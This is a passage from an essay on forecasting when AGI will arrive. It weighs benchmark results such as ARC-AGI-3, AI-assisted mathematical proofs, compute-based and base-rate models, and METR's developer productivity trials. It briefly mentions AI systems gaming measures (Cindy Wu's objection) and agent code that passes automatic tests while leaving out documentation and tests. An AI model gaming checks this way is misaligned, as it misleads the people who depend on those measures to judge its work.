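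LeCun's argument about the physical world has held up better. A robot that handled unfamiliar physical tasks as well as a child, after learning mainly from text, would count against it. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, he pointed out in November 2026 that no car could yet drive itself everywhere a person can, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Someone replied, correctly, that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. But hardly any of that training was driving, so the teenager is applying things learned elsewhere, which is the ability LeCun thinks machines lack.

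### Learning on the job

In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that employees are valuable largely because they get better at their jobs, by learning what their colleagues want and correcting their mistakes. A language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, so it begins each new conversation with the same abilities. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. He concluded that such models could not replace most office workers, and gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

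The missing ability is called continual learning. Developers could keep adjusting the parameters while people use the model, but Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that new training tends to overwrite what a network already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The human brain seems to avoid this by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus while the neocortex changes slowly.

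Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also listed continual learning among the capabilities current systems lack when he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away. He considered the problems solvable but difficult. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested in August that continual learning might be easier than it seemed, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. If a model deployed at a company became much better at its job over six months without its developer retraining it, that would count against Patel and Karpathy's view.

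### ARC-AGI

Chollet turned his definition into a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, where the second grid is the result of applying a hidden rule to the first. For example, the rule might be to fill green outlines with yellow. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry. The rules vary from task to task, so memorised answers should be of little use.

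The foundation that runs the test, ARC Prize, bases headline scores on tasks it does not publish. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version. Each task in the second version was solved by at least two members of the public. Up to ten people attempted each task, so a task could qualify even if eight failed, and a typical person would not necessarily score 100%.

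ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does and what the goal is, and loses marks for using more actions than people needed.

| Version | Launch | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | GPT-3: 0% | o3: 76% (December 2024); Gemini 3.1 Pro: 98% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Leading models: under 5% | Gemini 3 Deep Think: 85% (February 2026) |
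| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.37% | Claude Opus 5: 30.2% (July 2026); GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

Models took five years to come close to human scores on the first version, less than one year on the second, and just over five months on the third.

### Astra's two scores

Astra's two results come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. Astra also used different amounts of reasoning for the two headline scores. With reasoning set to "high" in both harnesses, it scored 54.8% with Standard and 99.9% with Provider Adapter.

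A harness can supply much of the problem-solving ability behind a model's score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes an April 2026 entry for which people built as much of their own intelligence into the harness as they could. It scored 95.3% on the public games, when leading models were scoring under 1% on the official test. If Astra's second harness had contained hints about the games, the 99.9% would be poor evidence about Astra. But preserved reasoning and compressed histories would be useful in any long task, and people also remember their recent reasoning. So the 99.9% is probably the better guide to what Astra can do, while the 62.7% is better for comparing it with other companies' models.

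The gap suggests that Astra loses something important when it has to rely on its own notes. More reasoning makes up for some of this, raising its score with the Standard harness from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the other harness, its score stayed above 98% throughout. Neither harness changes the model's parameters, so neither score measures learning over months, the subject of Patel's objection.

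Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. This is close to the result Chollet's argument seemed to rule out, and anyone who shared his view should have shortened their timelines at least somewhat. But outsiders cannot check how much practice Astra had. Because the games were private, OpenAI could not have trained it on the answers, but it could have trained it on thousands of similar games.

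OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's view that even a perfect score on its games would not prove that AGI had been created, because the games are closed and predictable in ways the world is not.

### New ideas in mathematics

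Another common claim is that language models can only recombine what people have written and will never produce a new idea. About two years before the results of autumn 2026, Patel asked Amodei why models that knew so much about so many fields had not made a discovery by connecting any of it. The mathematician Terence Tao told Patel in March 2026 that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

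Such connections had started to appear by then. In late 2025, The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem using techniques from an unexpected part of algebraic geometry, though peer review was still pending. In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart.

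In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results in them. One was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had never expected to see that proof in his lifetime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026).

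The next day, Marcus complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor how often the model failed. He thought the system might be a real step towards AGI or might only make clever use of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell which was true.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis states that the zeta function, apart from some well-understood cases, equals zero only at complex numbers with real part 1/2, which would tightly limit how irregularly the primes are spread. In his letter, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he planned to combine two quite different ideas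 from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right analogous case. He says that Claude then found many of the decisive steps and "far outpaced" him near the end, and that the work required far more mathematics than he had imagined as a student.

Few people had expected this so soon. A month earlier, Tao had said that the hypothesis needed something beyond current AI, and suggested 2050. A week before the announcement, the forecast on the site Metaculus was 2035.

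### What has been verified

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, jointly declared full confidence in the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two tools confirmed that the theorem matched the library's statement of the hypothesis, and that separate programs then checked the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). It is very unlikely, though possible, that the proof is wrong because all the checking programs had undetected bugs. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* (2026) describes a widely shared claim to have refuted the proof, which did not change the experts' verdict.

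The joint declaration covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved a generalised version, which Techno-Science describes as an extension of the same argument. Many of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University have since announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's. The Clay Institute cannot yet award a prize for either problem because its rules require publication, at least a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

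A computer can verify a proof that nobody understands, and Alpöge admits that he does not yet follow all of this one. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The shorter version should be easier to understand.

### Did the proof need new ideas?

Two days after the announcement, Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), but denied that it brought AGI closer in any obvious way. He noted that an exceptional mathematician had guided the work, and that it relied on Lean and a library of mathematics built over many years. Few other fields have comparable resources. He had heard of no new technique in the proof, and compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997, a feat of brute force that led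 to little else.

Marcus is right about the guidance and the tools, but his case for brute force is weaker. He cited a length of 250,000 pages, which Alpöge later said was a joke, and the shorter version suggests that much of the original was padding. Alpöge also credits Claude with a central step that he found astonishing. Other mathematicians will have to understand the proof before anyone can say how original it is. Unlike Deep Blue, which could only play chess, Claude also writes software and answers questions about law.

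The philosopher Toby Ord makes a narrower objection. He accepts that AI is starting to automate proof, but sees little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities. Both can be right, because the results are strong evidence that language models can connect ideas in new ways but little evidence that they can choose what is worth working on.

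### Moving the goalposts

People with short timelines often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, since chess, Go, conversation and research mathematics each seemed to need general intelligence until a machine managed it. Sceptics answer that each turned out to need less intelligence than people had thought. Patel defended this answer in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He wrote that if he had seen the 2025 models in 2020, he would have been certain they could automate half of all knowledge work. Because they could not, he concluded that such work involves more than he had realised.

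Sceptics can reasonably treat a passed test as weaker evidence of general intelligence if narrow systems have already passed several tests that seemed to need it. Suppose a general system would certainly pass some test, and a sceptic gives a narrow system a 5% chance. The likelihood ratio is then 20, meaning that a general system is 20 times as likely to pass as a narrow one. After seeing narrow systems pass the earlier tests, the sceptic may raise the 5% estimate to 50%, which reduces the ratio to 2.

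A sceptic who decides that a test didn't require general intelligence after an AI system passes it must also expect narrow systems to pass many more tests, including some with large consequences. If a system proved the Riemann hypothesis and the sceptic said that this took no general intelligence, the sceptic couldn't also be very confident that automating AI research requires it.

A critic's explanation is also more credible if it came before the result. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on checking answers would help mathematics more than other fields, so his account of the proof is not just an excuse made afterward. ARC Prize says its tests must get harder as AI improves, and uses them to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI. Each new version is therefore a fair measure of that gap, but anyone who said that language models would never solve the previous version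 was wrong.

### Who has changed position

Patel has changed his forecast the most. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, a week before the Riemann proof, he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and that AI at least as good as the best experts in every field would follow by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

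Patel maintains his earlier argument in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), where he still calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium problems but can't edit his videos. But he no longer thinks companies have to solve continual learning themselves before progress speeds up. He expects narrow systems to be good at AI research, because much of it produces measurable results, and to find the missing pieces. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is finding measures that a system can't game. Patel proposed several, including how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Astra had arguably already mastered unfamiliar games quickly in ARC-AGI-3, though those games are far smaller than commercial ones.

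Yudkowsky's reaction to the Riemann proof was similar to Patel's view. He expects the methods behind it to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. Marcus also thinks the proof depended on having a definite test, but for that reason he expects little from AI in fields without one. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, draws the broadest conclusion in Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, arguing that the proof shows a lack of "raw intelligence" is not holding AI back in other fields.

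Marcus and LeCun have not changed their views. Richard Sutton, known for arguing that methods that exploit more computation work best in the long run, has moved closer to Marcus's view and now doubts that language models are the way forward. By December 2025, two months after his interview, Karpathy was describing AI programming tools as an earthquake in his profession, but he was talking about programming and gave no new date for AGI.

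Ege Erdil, an AI researcher with longer timelines than most in these debates, still puts full automation at around 2040. But he gives about a 20% chance to AI that beats every human expert before 2029, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, the largest online computer game shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The first would meet one of Patel's tests on much harder games, and the second would start to answer LeCun's objection.

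## Estimates from computing power and from base rates

Forecasters who follow each new result may give the latest one too much weight, so some have started from things that change more slowly. One method is to estimate how much computation it will take to train a transformative AI and when developers will be able to afford it. Another is to look at how often people succeed at similarly ambitious projects, and mostly ignore what current AI can do.

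### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known forecast from computing power in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), while she worked at Open Philanthropy. She pictured a transformative model as one that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train such a model, so she compared the training with natural processes that have produced general intelligence, and called these comparisons biological anchors.

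The lowest anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. Joe Carlsmith's median estimate is that 10¹⁵ operations per second would match the brain. At that speed, a brain would perform about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years, about three times as many as GPT-3's training took. The highest anchor is the computation in the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution, which Cotra put at 10⁴¹ operations.

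Other anchors imagine a model about as large as a brain that learns the way current neural networks do. For these, the total is

operations per second of experience × seconds of experience per training example × number of examples.

Cotra took the number of operations per second from the brain and the number of examples from scaling laws. The length of an example depends on how long the model has to act before it gets feedback. Guessing the next word takes about a second, but mastering a difficult new skill might take hours. For instance, at 10¹⁵ operations per second, 20 trillion examples require 2 × 10²⁸ operations if each lasts a second, and 7 × 10³¹ if each lasts an hour.

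Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra spread 90% of her probability across the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. She then projected the price of computation, developers' spending on it, and algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed for the same result. She combined these estimates to get the probability that somebody could afford the training by any given year. Her median for transformative AI was about 2050.

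In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky called this the best available way to estimate when transformative AI will arrive, though he noted that it lacked the decades of expert work behind climate models. He considered it better for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of the report, was more critical. His main complaint in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* was its "ecumenical" approach, which gave some weight to anchors as much as 17 orders of magnitude apart.

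### Cotra's revision in 2022

Two years later Cotra, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median forward by ten years.

| Chance that transformative AI has arrived | Cotra's date in 2020 | Her date in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | 2064 | 2050 |

Her forecast for 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which she calculated was equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 3.

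Her most important reason, which had little to do with new results, was that she had decided AI could transform the world without first automating science in general. Automating most AI research would be enough, she thought, because it would soon lead to AI that could do the rest. If people would need ten years to develop an AI scientist, and automated AI researchers made the work go ten times as fast, it would take one year.

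This also changed her view of training. She had assumed that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which might require training examples lasting hours. She had seen little evidence that training models to learn this way was taking less computing power. But a model that only had to write code for AI research probably wouldn't need to learn so efficiently, so she gave more weight to estimates that assumed short training examples and added an anchor for scaling up language models to about the size of a brain.

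Cotra also now expected useful AI products to attract more investment and AI to speed up some of the research. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, and some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

Some evidence pointed toward longer timelines. Companies had been slower than Ajeya Cotra expected to build valuable products from language models. The Chinchilla result also implied that a brain-sized model would need more training data than she had assumed. One reader of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* objected that discovering a more efficient way to train models could only bring AGI closer. Another replied that the result raises the estimate of computing power needed if the forecaster assumes AGI requires a model of a certain size, but lowers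 it if the forecaster assumes AGI requires a certain prediction error.

Other readers thought it odd that the new forecast put 15 percentage points of probability on the four years from 2036 to 2040 and only 10 on the following decade. Cotra replied that the chance of success in a given year depends on how fast spending and computing power are growing. She argued that if AI had still not transformed the world by the 2040s, developers would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would find it hard to keep multiplying that. The readers accepted that growth would slow at some point but doubted that anyone could be so sure when.

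### Does the brain constrain the answer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected using the amount of computation in a brain or in evolution to date AGI, because he saw no good reason to expect AI to need a comparable amount. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who agreed with him argued that most of what makes a brain work is in its physical wiring, whereas AI runs on general-purpose chips and depends on software. The two could therefore perform the same number of operations and have very different abilities.

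Yudkowsky also expected somebody to discover a new approach that would make Cotra's projections irrelevant. If existing methods would take until the 2050s to reach AGI, he thought, people would probably find better ones before then, so timelines should be shorter than hers. Another commenter accepted the point about new approaches but argued that if AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet, more computation won't be enough, and Cotra's date is the earliest plausible one.

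The objection alone supports neither conclusion. If biology doesn't show how much computation AGI needs, a forecaster should spread probability over a wider range of dates, both earlier and later. Yudkowsky needs a separate argument to show that a new approach is likely to come soon.

He declined to give dates, saying that naming years was "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and that his stated probabilities might be worse than his intuitions. A reader complained that without dates nobody could check his accuracy. The lack of dates also makes his record hard to compare with Cotra's, although if AGI arrives in the next few years, he will have been right that 2050 was too late as a central estimate.

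### Which inputs were wrong

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thought Cotra had been right that AI would improve through growing computing power and steady gains in efficiency, and he saw no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky described. But he thought her growth rates were too low. He used John Crox's 2025 comparison of Epoch AI data with a later version of the model, built by Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson.

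| Yearly growth | Expected by Cotra and Davidson | Epoch's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in the largest training runs | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Both together ("effective compute") | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to AGI in the model at roughly twelve orders of magnitude. Starting in 2020, growth of 3.6 times a year covers that distance by 2042, and growth of 10.7 times a year covers it by 2032. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives 2033. Crox's full recalculation of Davidson's model gave 2030.

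Cotra said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition. They found that matching AlexNet, a leading system of 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of about two and a half years. She reasoned that researchers could aim directly at a simple benchmark but had no transformative model to measure progress against.

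Her adjustment made the error worse, but even the original 16 months would have been too slow, because growth of 3.0 times a year means the requirement halves every seven or eight months. Alexander explains that researchers had already made the easy improvements in image recognition, while much more remained to be found at the frontier of AI.

Her 2022 revision also left the mistake uncorrected, although a reader told her at the time that newer data suggested efficiency was doubling every year. A later commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that none of the about five changes that shortened her timelines was a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress.

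The growth rate matters more than moderate errors in the anchors. If AGI needs ten times as much computation as Cotra thought, that adds 1.8 years to the forecast at the growth she expected, but only about one year at the growth Epoch found. Alexander also notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. A brain-sized model with training examples of hours to days gives almost the same date as all the anchors combined, so Roodman's complaint makes little difference to the median.

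nostalgebraist had argued that the model mostly repeated an assumption that computing power would keep getting cheaper. He also mentioned, almost in passing, that the figures for algorithmic progress had little behind them, and that turned out to be the more important criticism. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities like this, where it should have used a range. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters' current medians.

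The corrected model doesn't independently confirm that AGI will arrive around 2030. Epoch's data show how fast effective compute has grown, but nobody can know how much of it AGI needs until AGI arrives. Alexander thinks the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it still seems to be from AGI, but this relies on the kind of judgement about current systems that Cotra was trying to avoid.

### Earlier predictions and Hanson's survey

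Forecasters who rely on base rates try to avoid such judgements, with some reason. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the earliest from the 1950s. More than a third were for a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were very similar to those of non-experts, and recent predictions were very similar to ones that had already failed.

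If people say in every decade that AGI is "about twenty years" away, hearing it again is almost no evidence about when AGI will arrive, because the likelihood ratio is close to 1. This is a good reason to ignore a prediction that comes without an explanation, but it isn't evidence that AGI is far away.

Robin Hanson thought researchers would be better at judging past progress than at predicting the future. From 2012 he informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years. They typically said 5 to 10%, and hardly any had noticed progress speeding up. Hanson therefore expected human-level AI to take 200 to 400 years at that pace.

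People know more about work they have watched than about work nobody has done yet. But the sample was small, and there is no agreed unit for the distance to human intelligence. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that progress continues at a constant rate. If a field covered 10% of the distance in 20 years and then doubled its speed at the start of each following decade, it would cover the remaining 90% in a little over 32 years, compared with 180 at the old pace.

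### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to forecast AGI without estimating how far AI has come. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. He imagines someone isolated since 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson asks what probability the person should give to AGI by a certain date.

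A traditional starting point is Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, it gives the next attempt a chance of 1/(n + 2). If each year counts as an attempt, somebody using this rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% within ten. Davidson considers this absurd, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed at once. He replaces the 2 with a number that depends on how hard the project looked at the start:

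chance of success in the next year = 1 / (n + 1/f),

where f is the chance of success in the first year. His preferred f is 1/300, which means even odds of AGI within the first 299 years.

By 2026, 70 years had passed without AGI, so the chance for the next year is 1/370, or 0.27%. The chance of ten more failures in a row is

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379,

because everything in between cancels. That leaves 10/379, or about 2.6%, for AGI by 2036.

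Seventy years without success have lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370, so decades of failure are a fairly weak argument for scepticism. Under this formula, a very low forecast comes mostly from a belief that AGI looked extremely hard in 1956.

Davidson also considered whether AGI might need many separate abilities, as some sceptics argue. He gave each ability an independent chance of success but kept the overall chance of AGI in the first century at 25%. His original calculation gave a 4.2% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 if it needed one ability, 5.4% if it needed two and 6.9% if it needed a hundred. The figure rises because nobody could have developed so many abilities in the early decades, so more of the 25% falls in later ones. The result assumes that the forecaster doesn't know how many abilities are still missing. Someone confident that several are missing would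 get a lower figure.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which ten thousand people work on AI probably makes more progress toward AGI than a year in which a hundred do. Davidson therefore also counted each 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI as an attempt. American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3% a year, which he treated as typical, while the number of AI papers had grown by about 11%. At those rates, one year of AI research contains as many attempts as 2.5 years of typical research.

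He counted computing power in the same way, with one attempt for each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. In one estimate, he treated five doublings of computation as equal to one doubling of research. If training runs keep growing 3.6 times a year, each year would count as about six ordinary years.

Both changes also add to the number of past failures, but the increase in future attempts matters more. With the same f of 1/300, the figures from 2026 are:

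| What counts as an attempt | Past attempts, in ordinary years | Attempts in the next ten years | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 70 | 10 | 2.6% |
| 1% more research | 174 | 25 | 5.0% |
| 1% more computation | about 230 | about 61 | about 10% |

The last figure requires training runs to grow more than 300,000-fold in ten years, which may be impossible. But Davidson cautiously assumed in 2021 that the largest run would cost $100 million by 2036, and by one estimate developers had reached that by early 2024. After averaging the three ways of counting and allowing for other uncertainties, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

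### The choice of reference class

The formula's estimate is only as reliable as its value of f, which Davidson based on four reference classes. He thought the arguments from all four were fairly weak. This table shows three of the classes and the chance each implies for the ten years to 2036.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036, counting years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 7.8% |
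| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 4.0% |
| Ambitious technologies, cautious estimate | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| Ambitious technologies, lowest defensible estimate | 1/3,000 | 0.3% |

The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson thinks they have the least in common with AGI. The ambitious technologies seem the most relevant, but estimates from that class alone range from 0.3% to 7.8%. The 11 scientific and technological successes on his list took a median of 75 years to complete. The list leaves out failed projects, so he had to guess how much to lower the rate.

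Davidson's remaining reference class was a check against absurd results. If scientists are trying to build ten transformative technologies and the same formula applies to each, f has to be low enough that they don't all seem likely to arrive within a few decades. Davidson used this check to argue for an f below 1/100. His reasoning resembles Tobias Baumann's objection to giving every extreme event a 10% chance.

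Forecasters also have to choose when to start counting failures to build AGI. People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, so the count could start in 5000 BC. In Davidson's 2020 calculation, that reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, however easy AGI looked at first. But technology advanced far less in an ancient year than it does in a modern one. When Davidson weighted years by economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 counted as only about 100 to 200 modern years.

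Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) concludes that the reference classes, together with the adjustments for research and computation, matter more than any other part of the framework. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is much more about the history of technology than about AI itself. They describe how, in the early 1900s, the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated the growth of coal production and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that any one technology eventually levels off, but argues that new ones take over and keep overall progress exponential. Forecasters will therefore expect AI to slow down if they compare it with coal, but not if they compare it with the succession of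 technologies Kurzweil describes.

A base rate can therefore contain as much personal judgement as an inside view. Its advantage is that other people can see which cases the forecaster chose and recalculate the answer with different ones.

### How often technology jumps

To find out how often technologies make sudden leaps, AI Impacts studied nearly 40 historical trends, such as the height of buildings, the size of ships and the power of explosives. In 2020 it reported finding ten events that each clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. They included the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and a material that became superconducting at a much higher temperature than any before it.

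About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. This probably overstates how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends that might contain one. Even so, the average was only about one jump per trend every thousand years, so anyone who expects AI to jump to human level from far below needs strong reasons.

Short timelines don't usually require such a leap, however. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 each year, it can increase by twelve orders of magnitude in twelve years without departing from its trend. A lasting change in the rate of progress can also matter more for timelines than a single leap. AI Impacts found that many trends had changed speed sharply, often around the time of a jump. Alexander sees two such changes in AI, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024.

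### When a base rate should give way

A base rate is a forecast for someone who has little other evidence. About 40% of teams like Kahneman's never finished their curriculum, but that figure no longer applies to a team that has finished. Davidson likewise meant his own figures as a starting point that people should revise. In 2021 he thought they were too high for the next few years, because AI was still so far from AGI.

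If the person he imagined came out of isolation in late 2026, they would learn that AI systems can prove famous theorems and finish programming tasks that take people days. Their 2.6% forecast is equivalent to odds of about 1 to 37. A likelihood ratio of 20 for this news would raise the forecast to 35%, and a ratio of 100 would raise it to 73%.

The starting probability determines how much evidence a forecaster needs. Reaching even odds of AGI by 2036 requires a likelihood ratio of 37 if the starting probability is based on years, but only about 9 if it is based on computation. However, the computation-based probability of 10% already allows for the growth of training runs, so it partly includes any improvement that came from making models bigger.

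## Experiments on productivity and evidence from the economy

In the winter of 2025–26, most company executives in a large survey said AI had not affected their firms' productivity. Many forecasters with longer timelines give more weight to findings like this than to AI's test scores.

A test covers the parts of a job that somebody could write down and score, and AI companies can train their models on similar problems. An employer pays for the whole job, including the parts nobody thought to test, and bears the cost of mistakes. If AI could do most of what workers do, somebody should be making or saving a great deal of money from it. But economic evidence arrives late, because companies take time to change how they work.

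### METR's trial

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI made programmers faster at their ordinary work (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 participants were developers of well-known open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

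Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss for each task then decided whether the developer could use AI on it. If so, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The coin toss stopped them from saving AI for the tasks that suited it best. Because they chose the tasks beforehand, writing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces with AI would not count as higher productivity.

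The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Those with AI took 19% longer.

| | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

Screen recordings showed that the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that the AI could add little, and the slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well help on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

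Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's own tests, which seems hard to reconcile with a slowdown. Early experiments on some of the same projects may explain why both results occurred. Agents often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. Such work can pass an automatic test even though a maintainer would send it back. The trial is therefore good evidence that benchmarks overstated how useful AI was on mature projects in early 2025, but it couldn't show how quickly that would change.

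The developers still mistakenly believed AI had saved them time after weeks of using it. This finding will stay relevant for longer, because it means that even sincere self-reports are weak evidence of a speed-up.

### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on the time either group took.

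METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but that AI could finish in two.

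An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose AI cuts eight tasks from 2 hours each to 1.9, and two more from 20 hours each to 2, saving 66% of the developer's total time. If the developer withholds the two long tasks from the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, which made it unclear how many hours a task had taken. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing.

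The missing tasks do not justify assuming an arbitrarily large speed-up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure and found a speed-up of only about 20%.

Self-reported gains are far higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but respondents said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Looking back, they thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial's participants were different people doing different work, but METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

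### More code and more products

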